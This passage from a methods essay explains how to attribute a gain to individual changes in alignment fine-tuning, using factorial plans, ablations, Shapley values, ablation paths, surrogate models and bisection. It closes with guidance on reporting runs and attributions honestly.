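Some main effects were clear. Alpaca and UltraChat, two general instruction sets, helped on most benchmarks, and FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, hurt on most. Mathematics data helped with mathematics. But some base models gained from nearly every dataset and others from hardly any, and two datasets with similar effects on one model could have conflicting effects on another. Harada and colleagues' grid suggests that a new dataset tested on one base model could affect the next quite differently.

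They support this with a significance test, which found that the relationships between datasets vary more from model to model than the relationships between benchmarks do. The pattern is plausible, but the p-value of under 0.01 is too low because the test treats every pair of models as independent evidence. The 45 pairs come from only ten models, and each model appears in nine of them.

Harada and colleagues' best-known finding is that datasets with lower *perplexity*, meaning text that the base model already predicts well, tended to produce larger gains. They call this a law. But the grid varied whole datasets, which also differ in subject, style and difficulty, so the gains may not be due to perplexity itself. To test that, researchers would have to change perplexity while holding the content fixed, for example by having the base model rephrase the same answers.

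The comparison of dataset sizes has a similar limitation. The 20,000-example models were not consistently more accurate than the 1,000-example ones. Harada and colleagues switched to a constant learning rate for this comparison so that both sizes would have the same schedule. But at the same batch size, the larger set gives 20 times as many updates per epoch, so the harm from longer training may have offset the benefit of more data.

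### Plans for 4, 8 and 16 runs

The team in the invented example already has two useful runs, the baseline and the combined retrain. Both runs count towards the budget as long as the code, the test and the judge haven't changed since.

Four runs are enough to divide the changes into two groups and train every combination of the groups. It makes sense to group the lower learning rate with the added data, because smaller steps need more updates, and to leave the larger beta by itself. Since the baseline and the run with all the changes already exist, only two new runs are needed, one with just the larger beta and one with the lower learning rate and the added data.

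| | Old beta | Larger beta |
|---|---|---|
| Old learning rate and data | 60 | 63 |
| New learning rate and data | 76 | 72 |

The team finds the best configuration and sees that the larger beta helps only at the old settings, but it can't tell how much of the gain came from the learning rate and how much from the data. The grouping was also partly lucky, because grouping B and C would have given scores of 60, 66, 65 and 72, and the team would not have known that a better configuration existed. If there is compute for two more runs, it would be useful to rerun the configurations that scored 76 and 72 with a second seed, because a 4-point difference between single runs could be chance.

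With eight runs, the team can and should train every combination of three changes. For four changes, the resolution IV plan is a good choice. For five to seven, eight runs allow only resolution III, so the team would do better to shorten the list first with the quick checks on answers, checkpoints and data described earlier.

Sixteen runs are enough to train all eight combinations of three changes with two seeds each. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the standard error of a main effect falls to 1.0 point, and the repeats also provide an estimate of the noise. For five changes, the resolution V plan separates all the main effects and two-way interactions, provided higher-order interactions are small, but it leaves no runs for repeats. For six or more changes, it is usually better to use eight runs for screening and choose the other eight after seeing the results. Two or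 three of those eight should retrain the winner and its closest rival with fresh seeds, to correct for luck in the selection.

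## How can credit be divided after a combined change has worked?

The team in the invented example lowered the learning rate (A), raised beta (B), added general data (C) and retrained once. The score rose from 60 to 72, and the team wants to know how much each change contributed to the 12-point gain. To find out, it has to train some of the configurations it skipped and choose a rule for turning their scores into credit, though different rules can assign very different amounts of credit to the same change.

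### Reverting one change at a time

The most direct check starts from the successful configuration, puts one setting back to its old value and retrains.

| Change reverted | Score without it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| A, lower learning rate | 65 | 72 − 65 = +7 |
| B, larger beta | 76 | 72 − 76 = −4 |
| C, general data | 62 | 72 − 62 = +10 |

The run without B is useful in any case, because it is the best of the eight configurations. But the three credits sum to 13, and the gain was only 12. Reverting A removes A's own effect along with its interactions with B and C, and reverting C removes the interaction between A and C a second time. Reverting each change in turn therefore counts every two-way interaction twice. Adding each change alone counts no interactions, and those gains sum to 11. The discrepancy would be much larger if the three changes worked only together, because reverting any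 one of them would then lose all 12 points, and the credits would sum to 36.

All three credits also depend on the single run that scored 72. If a lucky seed raised that score by 3 points, each credit is 3 points too high. Teams usually run ablations on their best model, whose score probably includes some luck, so they should measure the losses from the average score of the same settings over fresh seeds.

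### Adding the changes in sequence

The team can also start from the baseline, add the changes one by one, and credit each with the rise in score that follows. These credits always sum to the total gain of 12, because each step starts where the last one ended. Since the team has already run the baseline and the full combination, it needs only two new runs. A results table in which each row adds one more change uses this method.

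| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +6 | −4 | +10 |
| A, C, B | +6 | −4 | +10 |
| B, A, C | −1 | +3 | +10 |
| B, C, A | +7 | +3 | +2 |
| C, A, B | +14 | −4 | +2 |
| C, B, A | +7 | +3 | +2 |
| Average | +6.5 | −0.5 | +6.0 |

The credit for the lower learning rate ranges from −1 to 14 points, depending on when the team adds it. Even an honest team can mislead readers this way, because listing the changes in the order it thought of them still means reporting only one of six possible orders.

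### The Shapley value

The last row of the table gives the *Shapley values*, a rule from game theory for sharing what a group has earned. A change's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Two of the six orders put A first, two put it last, and one each puts it directly after B or C alone, so

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{2}{6}(66-60) + \tfrac{1}{6}(62-63) + \tfrac{1}{6}(76-62) + \tfrac{2}{6}(72-65) = 6.5$$

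Adding A's effect alone to half of each interaction it takes part in gives the same number, 6 − 3.5 + 4 = 6.5. In general, the Shapley value splits every interaction equally among the changes involved.

These values match the main effects from the planned factorial only because the three-way interaction here is zero. The two measures can differ because the Shapley value doesn't weight the four comparisons for each change equally, as a main effect does. If the 12-point gain appeared only when all three changes were made together, each change would have a main effect of 3 points and a Shapley value of 4, so the main effects would total 9 points and the Shapley values 12.

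*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) compares these rules for investment strategies, with a strategy's features in place of training changes. It recommends the Shapley value because it is the only rule that meets four conditions: the credits and the baseline sum to the final result, the baseline keeps its own score, features with identical effects get equal credit, and a feature's credit does not fall if its contributions stay the same or rise.

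The conditions are reasonable, but no experiment shows that A and C should each get 4 of the 8 points they gain by working together. The split also depends on how the team counts its changes. Suppose a new dataset and a new prompt format gain 12 points together and nothing apart, so each gets 6. If the team instead counts the dataset's prompts and answers as separate changes, and any gain requires all three changes, each gets 4 points and the dataset's total rises to 8.

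| Rule | A | B | C | New runs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add alone | +6 | +3 | +2 | 3 | What would this change do for the old configuration? |
| Revert alone | +7 | −4 | +10 | 3 | What would the new configuration lose without it? |
| Add in the order B, A, C | −1 | +3 | +10 | 2 | What did each step add in this order? |
| Shapley value | +6.5 | −0.5 | +6 | 6 | How can the 12 points be shared without favouring an order? |

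A Shapley value doesn't predict what happens when the team reverts a change. The larger beta looks almost harmless with a value of −0.5, but removing it raises the score by 4 points. The general data has a value of 6, but removing it lowers the score by 10. A team deciding whether to keep a change in its current model needs the score from reverting it, while adding one change to an older model is a separate decision that requires the score from adding that change alone.

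Testing a safeguard by adding it alone to the baseline can badly undervalue it. In one of Moehle and colleagues' examples, a limit on a portfolio's risk earned no credit for reducing risk when added this way, because the baseline was already low-risk. Similarly, a larger beta could look useless if a team tested it on a model that training was barely changing, but still be necessary at a higher learning rate.

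The main drawback of the Shapley value is that it requires results for all $2^k$ combinations of $k$ changes, or 1,024 for ten changes. Moehle and colleagues suggest averaging over a random sample of orders, but each order of ten changes can need nine new training runs. If only two-way interactions matter, 20 new runs are enough for ten changes, with one run adding each change alone and another reverting it. The credit from adding a change alone includes none of its interactions and the credit from reverting it includes all of them, so their average is exactly the Shapley value. For A that is (6 + 7)/2 = 6.5. If the averages don't sum to the total gain, the difference comes from either noise or higher-order interactions.

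### Redundant changes

Reverting one change at a time is badly misleading when either of two changes would have been enough. Suppose a model refuses 30 per cent of harmless requests because fine-tuning changed it too much. Either halving the number of epochs or lowering the learning rate would cut this to 10 per cent, and the team gets the same 10 per cent by doing both. Reverting either change alone leaves over-refusal at 10 per cent, so each looks worthless, but reverting both returns over-refusal to 30 per cent.

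Testing each change alone credits it with the full 20 points. Adding them in sequence credits the first with 20 and the second with none, and the Shapley value credits each with 10. Removing either change from the combined run credits it with zero, because the other still produces the full gain. None of these results is wrong, but a team that has seen only the two zeros is likely to make a bad decision.

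Before dropping the changes that looked worthless, the team can check for this mistake with one more training run that leaves them *all* out. If the score holds, the team can drop them. If it falls by more than chance would explain, some of the changes had overlapping effects that hid their value when they were removed separately, and the team can put them back one at a time.

### The ablation path of Fawcett and Hoos

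Fawcett and Hoos (2016), in *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation*, automated the sequential method and used the scores to set the order. Their procedure needs an old configuration, a new one, a set of test problems and a measure of performance. In each round it tries every remaining change and keeps the one that gives the best result. In the invented example it would add A (66), then C (76), then B (72), so the score would peak before the last step.

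For $p$ changes, the procedure tests at most $p(p+1)/2$ configurations. With three changes, this saves only one run over testing every combination, but with 20 changes it takes at most 210 runs instead of more than a million.

Fawcett and Hoos applied it to programs that solve problems in logic, optimisation and planning, after an automatic tuner had changed 20 to 35 settings in each. In all five cases, between one and four changes accounted for more than 95 per cent of the improvement. For a logic solver called SPEAR, one change out of 21 accounted for 99.92 per cent. That figure depends heavily on the measure, which was average solving time with a large penalty for unsolved problems. The one change cut the average from 570 seconds to 1.8. The other 20 together cut it to 1.3, a saving of only about half a second but more than a quarter of the remaining time.

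Alignment teams shouldn't expect credit to be as concentrated in a few settings as it is after automatic tuning. An automatic tuner alters many settings that have no effect, while a team usually has a reason for each change it makes.

The greedy path can also miss other settings that produce much of the same gain. On one set of planning problems, working forward from the old configuration picked out two settings that achieved 86 per cent of the gain, while working back from the new configuration picked out two different settings that achieved 88 per cent. These shares add up to far more than 100 per cent, so the two pairs were largely redundant with each other. Fawcett and Hoos ran the procedure in both directions partly for this reason.

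Settings that work only in combination cause a different problem. One setting in the planner had no effect unless another took certain values. Changing that other setting did little by itself, so the procedure left it until late. On one set of problems, the procedure changed it fifteenth of 16, which made no difference. The sixteenth change then cut the average time from 1.01 to 0.66 seconds and received all the credit. A fine-tuning team that switches from DPO to SimPO and also adjusts SimPO's target margin should revert the two together, since the margin has no effect under DPO.

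Fawcett and Hoos dropped weak configurations after a few test problems, which cut the analysis of one solver from 32 days of processor time to 4.6. This would save much less in fine-tuning, where most of the compute goes into training the model before the first test.

### HyperSHAP

*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses the scores of all combinations of changes instead of a single path. The method needs a reference configuration, the configuration to explain, a dataset, a performance measure and a score for every subset of the changes. It reports Shapley values and the interactions behind them, so a team can see whether two changes reinforce each other or overlap. In the invented example, it would report the −7 interaction between A and B next to beta's value of −0.5.

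HyperSHAP can also credit settings with what tuning them *could* achieve. When Wever and colleagues explained one tuned configuration of a transformer, the initial learning rate got most of the credit. When they looked at how much tuning each setting could help, the learning rate and the optimiser's momentum were equally important, with a negative interaction. Tuning the momentum could have produced a similar improvement, but the tuner happened to use the learning rate. A team that looked only at its own configuration might wrongly conclude that momentum doesn't matter.

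Interactions among more than three settings added little in the tests. If that also holds for alignment fine-tuning, teams can usually ignore these interactions.

### Credit from a model fitted to past runs

Most teams cannot train every combination. They may instead use existing runs to fit a statistical model that predicts the score from the settings, then calculate the credit from its predictions. Biedenkapp, Lindauer and colleagues (2017) did this for the Fawcett and Hoos procedure in *Efficient Parameter Importance Analysis via Ablation with Surrogates*. Their version was 33 to 14,727 times faster than the version that drops weak configurations early, not counting data collection.

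The fitted model's predictions were fast but less reliable than real runs. Across six test cases, the full procedure with real runs found eight important changes. The fitted model found five of them and wrongly flagged nine others, five of those in one case where even the full procedure generalised poorly. The early-dropping version also found five and wrongly flagged three others. In one planning case, the fitted model failed to learn the interaction between the two linked planner settings, so it changed only one of them.

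Biedenkapp and colleagues had between 33,000 and 200,000 measurements for each case, while a fine-tuning team might have 30. Wever and colleagues examined the prediction model of an automatic tuner as it collected about 6,000 evaluations. The model identified the most important settings early, but it needed many more evaluations to estimate the interactions accurately. With only a few dozen runs, its estimates of the interactions would probably be mostly noise.

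Gaps in the past runs are as harmful as having too few runs. If every run with the general data also used the lower learning rate, the data can't separate their effects, but the fitted model will still produce a number for each. A regression fitted only to the baseline and the combined retrain, with a penalty on large coefficients, would give A, B and C 4 points each, and that equal split would come entirely from the fitting rule. Attribution depends on the configurations between the old one and the new one, but in one of Biedenkapp and colleagues' cases, the model was less certain about these because the tuner had tested them less.

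Public results can't fill the gaps either. *MODELLENS* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1.62 million evaluation records to predict which model suits a new task. The records cover 47,000 models and 9,600 datasets, so at most 0.4 per cent of the possible pairs have a score, and they mix different metrics and test conditions. A fitted model is most useful for choosing which configurations to train next, because those runs will correct its mistakes.

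### Searching by halves

Sometimes a combined change makes one behaviour worse, and the team only wants to find the cause. When programmers face this problem and the changes have a fixed order, they usually use git bisect, which tests the version in the middle and repeats the search in whichever half contains the switch from working to broken. Finding the cause among sixteen changes takes four tests. *BISCEPTER* (2026) adapts the method to large systems, where each test takes substantial resources, by choosing a version that splits the *probability* of finding the fault in half. A team that strongly suspects its learning rate can do the same by testing that change first.

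Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, extended the search to changes with no fixed order and called it delta debugging. Within a few hours, his program searched 178,000 changed lines and found the one change that had broken a tool. It splits the changes into two halves and applies each half to the old version. If one half fails, the search continues there. If both halves pass, the failure requires changes from each, so the program searches each half with the other still applied, which lets it find some interactions. If there are eight changes and the failure requires all of them, the program needs 14 tests.

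The method assumes that adding more changes never repairs a failing version, and that only one set of changes is responsible. Interactions in fine-tuning can easily break both assumptions. Suppose the team searches for whatever raises its score to at least 65. If it tests A first, it gets 66 and credits the learning rate. If it first tests B and C together, it gets 65, then 63 for B alone and 62 for C alone, and concludes that the gain needs both. Adding B to A lowers the score from 66 to 62, so adding a change can also undo a success. If the team raises the threshold to 70, the search returns A and C.

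Noise does even more harm, because the search never goes back to a half it has ruled out. Suppose one of eight changes lowers a safety score by 4 points, and the team calls a run bad if it scores below the midpoint between the old and new scores. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the team misjudges each run 16 per cent of the time, and a three-step search picks the wrong change about 40 per cent of the time. *Time Travel* (2025) makes the same objection for software: if a test gives inconsistent results, the search is no longer guaranteed to find the right change.

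Training five seeds at each step cuts the error to about 4 per cent, but takes 15 runs. A balanced plan of 16 runs would estimate the effects of all eight changes, each with a standard error of 1 point, without mixing them up with two-way interactions. Halving is better suited to clear, repeatable failures, such as a model that never ends its answers after a change to the prompt template.

### Cheaper substitutes for full retrains

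The evidence described earlier suggests that substituting a smaller model works fairly well for choosing an SFT learning rate but is unreliable for DPO, where rankings reversed between small and large models. Those studies only looked at which configuration was good. Dividing credit is a stricter test because the *sizes* of the differences must also carry over to the large model.

Shorter runs have a more predictable bias. They were good enough to discard poor configurations in the DPO landscape study. But a lower learning rate makes slower progress, so restoring the higher rate can look like an improvement in a short run even if it would do harm in a full one. Changes to the learning rate, its schedule, the number of epochs or the amount of data therefore need full-length runs. A change to the wording of refusals is safer to test in a short run.

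Merging weights looks cheapest of all. A team could train one LoRA adapter on each of three datasets, add the resulting weight changes together in every combination, and test all eight models after only three training runs. To see when this matches real training, take one step of plain gradient descent on each of two datasets, with learning rate $\eta$ and gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$. Merging the two separate steps moves the weights by $-\eta(g_1+g_2)$. Taking the steps one after the other moves them by approximately

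$$-\eta(g_1+g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1$$

where $H_2$ describes how the second gradient changes as the weights move. The extra term is the effect of the first dataset on what the model learns from the second. It is small for a slight fine-tune, but it can build up over hundreds of steps, and the merged model leaves it out. Merging can therefore miss the very interactions the team is looking for. It also can't imitate a change to beta or the learning rate, because those settings alter how the model learns from all the data.

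The team can use the two full runs it already has to check any substitute that involves training. If a small model doesn't improve from the baseline to the combined configuration, it has no gain to divide. If it does improve, the match is only weak evidence for its split, since many different splits produce the same total. The team should then confirm at full size any result it plans to act on. If the small-model results favor dropping the larger beta, one full run without it that scores 76 would confirm this, unless scores vary by several points between seeds.

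## What should a report of such a comparison contain?

Readers can check an attribution only if they know which runs the team made and what differed between them. Many papers give only the final configuration, its score and a baseline, which is enough for someone who wants to use the model but doesn't explain why it improved.

| What to report | The error it prevents |
|---|---|
| What differed between successive runs | Crediting one setting when another changed too |
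| The diagnosis, dated before the retrain | Choosing an explanation to fit the result |
| Every run, including crashed and abandoned ones | Mistaking the best of many attempts for a typical result |
| Tuning runs and compute for each method | Crediting a method with the effect of a longer search |
| The number of seeds and the score of each | Mistaking a lucky seed for an effect |
| Which evaluations guided choices and which the team held out | Trusting a score that selection has inflated |
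| Any change to the judge, prompt or scoring code | Crediting training with a change in measurement |

The record of differences matters most, and it can be short. In the invented example it might look like this, with one failed run added:

| Run | Compared with | What differed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Baseline | 60 |
| 2 | Run 1 | Lower learning rate, larger beta, general data added (so more updates) | 72 |
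| 3 | Run 2 | Learning rate ten times higher | None, training diverged |
| 4 | Run 2 | Beta back to its old value | 76 |
| 5 | Run 2 | General data removed (so fewer updates) | 62 |

The notes in brackets record a side effect of the chosen settings. Manacá's developers published the example counts for each round, including failed attempts, so readers can tell that the larger mixtures also trained for longer.

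If the judge changes between two runs, the team should keep the old answers and score both models again with the new judge. Otherwise some of the 12-point gain may come from the new judge giving higher scores.

### Writing the diagnosis down first

*Preregistration* means recording the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting the data, with a date that the researchers can't alter. It suits a planned factorial experiment, but for an ordinary retrain, a dated note of a few lines is enough.

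The note should contain a prediction more specific than a higher score. If the team predicts only that each of its three changes will raise the score, a rise to 72 supports all three diagnoses equally. The team could instead predict that the general data will stop the model from refusing harmless questions on the topics the data cover. If refusals fall no further on those topics than on others, the diagnosis behind that change looks doubtful, even though the score rose.

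The effects of the lower learning rate and the larger beta are harder to tell apart, because both should keep the model closer to its starting point. A team that tries to write a separate prediction for each will notice this before retraining, while it can still plan another run.

Krishnamachari advises researchers to choose one primary metric before the experiment and keep to it, and to report the secondary metrics whether or not they look good. He also recommends briefly describing where the method does not help. For safety training, the primary metric could be the refusal rate on harmful requests, with over-refusal and general ability as secondary metrics.

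### Matching the claim to the runs

A paper about the invented example might contain this paragraph:

> The first model had drifted too far from its starting point. A lower learning rate, a larger beta and more varied data corrected this and raised the score from 60 to 72. The result confirms the diagnosis and shows that all three changes are essential.

Most of it is unsupported, and the claim about beta is false. What the team can write instead depends on which runs it made. With only the baseline and the combined retrain, it can say that the new configuration did better:

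> A configuration with a lower learning rate, a larger beta and added general data scored 72, and the old configuration scored 60. Each score comes from one seed. No run tested the changes separately.

To claim that a configuration is better, and not just the one model trained with it, the team needs several training runs of each configuration with different seeds, or a good estimate from earlier work of how much results vary between seeds.

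Ablations support a claim about what each change does in the configuration from which the team removed it:

> In the new configuration, restoring the old learning rate lowered the score from 72 to 65, and removing the general data lowered it to 62. Restoring the old beta raised it to 76.

The opening phrase is necessary because the larger beta helped at the old learning rate. The last sentence is also necessary, because a team that reported only the two ablations that lowered the score would leave readers believing that the larger beta had helped too.

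A replicated factorial supports a claim about average effects. Suppose the team trains all eight combinations with two seeds each, the seeds vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the averages match the scores in the example:

> Across all eight combinations, the lower learning rate raised the score by 6.5 points on average (95 per cent interval 4.2 to 8.8) and the general data raised it by 6.0 (3.7 to 8.3). The larger beta had no clear average effect (−0.5, interval −2.8 to 1.8), but its effect was 7 points worse at the lower learning rate than at the higher one (interval 2.4 to 11.6).

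This average covers one starting model and two values of each setting. It isn't a forecast for a third learning rate or another model.

None of the three rewrites mentions drift, because none of the scores measures how far the model moved. To keep less drift as an explanation, the team would have to report each model's KL divergence from the starting model. A smaller divergence alongside a higher score would fit that explanation but wouldn't prove it.

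A carefully worded result can still sound strong. Krishnamachari compares two reports of the same job-scheduling simulation. The weak one claims a 60 per cent cut in average delay. The strong one gives a cut of 63 to 92 per cent over 30 seeds and four levels of load, and includes a condition under which the advantage shrinks, so readers know when to expect the benefit.

### A study that listed its departures

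Large sets of runs rarely go exactly as planned. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) shows how to report what changed from the plan. It examines whether improvements to separate stages add up in systems that look up documents before a language model answers. It doesn't involve fine-tuning.

The eight stages have two to five options each, which gives 30,720 possible configurations. Levy and colleagues planned to run 242 of them, which an algorithm selected so as to estimate the main effects and two-way interactions as precisely as possible. They ran 167. An appendix reproduces the original plan and lists the departures, including these:

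| Planned | Done | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 242 configurations | 167 | 63 dropped along with one component, 12 failed |
| 2,300 questions per configuration | 93 for retrieval | Limits on access to the language model |
| One joint test of all 28 pairs of stages | Separate tests of each pair and a follow-up experiment | Too little data for 232 parameters |
| Two configurations compared on five benchmarks | Four configurations compared on one mixture of three | Two planned benchmarks not run |

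The paper had three hypotheses. The first was that interactions would explain at least 20 per cent of the variation in *faithfulness*, which is how well the retrieved documents support an answer. They explained less than that, as the main text acknowledges. The second was that a balanced configuration would offer a better trade-off than the most elaborate one, but the planned test was not run. The results supported the third, that the ranking of configurations changes with the size of the document collection.

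Because the paper includes its plan, readers can check the headline result against it. The abstract leads with the finding that the three best retrieval techniques, which should together have improved retrieval by 47 per cent, improved it by only 17 per cent. This is useful evidence that separate gains may not add up. But the planned test concerned faithfulness, and the abstract doesn't mention that this test failed.

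Readers can also find problems that the list leaves out. Under the original rules, a configuration needed at least 200 valid questions to enter the main analysis, so none of the 167 would have qualified. The 63 dropped configurations all used a component that had shown no benefit in a small separate test. That test measured retrieval, not faithfulness, and it judged the component alone, which the paper itself criticises. The reasons given for some departures also vary. The paper attributes the absence of a large benchmark to licensing in one place and to infrastructure in another.

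Levy and colleagues call their hypotheses "pre-declared" rather than preregistered, because no outside body recorded the date. They fixed the plan internally with a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone edits the file. A hash shows when someone wrote a file only if an independent party recorded the hash at the time. Readers also need the file to check the hash, and here the design and the raw scores are available only on request.

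Authors often don't keep such promises. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, and for 93 per cent of them the data never arrived. Even so, the disclosure by Levy and colleagues is far better than usual, and every criticism above relies on it.

### What existing checklists ask

The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to answer a 16-question checklist. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist* applies to papers on language processing. REFORMS, a 32-item checklist, covers science that uses machine learning as a tool. Kapoor and colleagues place research on machine learning methods outside its scope, which excludes most fine-tuning papers, but they say parts of it could still be useful for such research.

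| Topic | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review | Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | How authors chose the settings | Search method, best values, and the data used for tuning | Details of tuning and of how authors selected the reported model |
| Failed or unused runs | Whether they needed extra compute | Results of tuning runs, even if stopped early | Descriptions of all models trained |
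| Repeated runs | What the error bars capture | Whether a figure is a single run, a mean or a maximum | Uncertainty estimates and how authors calculated them |
| Ablations | No question | No question | No question |
| Order of changes and reasons for them | No question | No direct question | No question |

ACL Rolling Review comes closest to requesting a history of iterations. It asks authors to report manual tuning as well as automatic searches, so readers can follow the process that led to the final result. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) examines an older checklist for the same field, which included items for the exact number of training and evaluation runs and the range searched for each setting.

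Neither includes a question about what changed from one run to the next, or why. The team in the example could give complete answers about tuning, seeds and compute, and still credit the larger beta with part of the 12 points. It would help to also ask "How many settings differed between the runs you compare?" and "Which of them did you test separately?"

Checklists seem to change what authors provide. According to Kapoor and colleagues, about half the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce the results. The share rose to over 75 per cent after the conference introduced a checklist in 2019, though other changes between the two years may have contributed. Publishing the completed checklists may add some pressure. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that readers of accepted papers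 can now see the authors' answers.

### Objections to fuller reporting

A complete log takes little time to keep if the team updates it as it works, since training software can save every setting and a short script can list the differences between two saved files. People then have to add only the reasons for the changes and any changes the software doesn't track, such as a new judge.

Reconstructing the work later is much harder. Kapoor and colleagues describe two journal editors who spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers and succeeded with seven. Language models may make the reporting itself easier. In a 2024 trial, NeurIPS gave authors automatic feedback on their checklist answers, and 35 of 78 survey respondents named specific changes that they would make. (The trial shows that the feedback was useful, but not that it saved time.)

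A log can also grow too long to read. A team with thousands of experiments and evaluations, like Tülu 3's, can release the full log as a data file and print only the total number of runs and the runs that led to the final configuration.

A stronger objection from laboratories is that their recipes are commercially valuable. NeurIPS partly accepts this, since it lets authors decline to release their code. But most of the information needed to judge an attribution isn't secret. A laboratory can say that it raised beta without giving the value, and can say how many other settings it changed and whether it reverted any of them. In its account of its April 2025 update, OpenAI named several of the changes but kept the recipe private. Outsiders can't reproduce a result from such a report, but they can see whether the laboratory claims more than the runs support. A laboratory could also publish a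 hash of its full log at the time, so that an auditor could later confirm that nobody had edited the log since, though not that it was complete to begin with.

Some researchers rightly object that exploratory work shouldn't have to meet confirmatory standards. A team still looking for the cause of a failure can't preregister hypotheses it hasn't thought of, and forcing it to stick to a plan would waste compute. The report should instead label the work as exploratory. Kapoor and colleagues cite the view that iterative research has great value, provided that researchers tell readers how they worked. Confirmatory standards should apply only when a team turns something it noticed into a general claim. The team then needs fresh seeds and a test it hasn't used to make choices.

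Failed runs may also become easier to publish, since NeurIPS (2026) now lists negative results as a type of contribution.

### A minimum report

The team in the example could meet all three objections with a table of differences like the one above and half a page of notes:

| Item | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Exploratory. The team chose runs 3 to 5 after seeing the result of run 2 |
| Diagnosis before run 2 | Learning rate too high, beta too low, data too narrow |
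| Runs | Five, of which one diverged |
| Seeds | One per run |
| Evaluation | Held out until run 4, then used to choose run 4 over run 2, so the 76 may be too high |
| Judge and prompts | The same for every run |
| Withheld | Exact settings and training data |
| Claim | Run 4 scored highest. In the configuration of run 2, restoring the old beta raised the score and removing the general data lowered it |

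A team that kept the log could fill this in within an hour, and nothing in it would help a competitor copy the model. Readers could see that no run reverted the learning rate alone, so its share of the gain is still unknown. If the team compared two methods, it would also need to state how many tuning runs each received.
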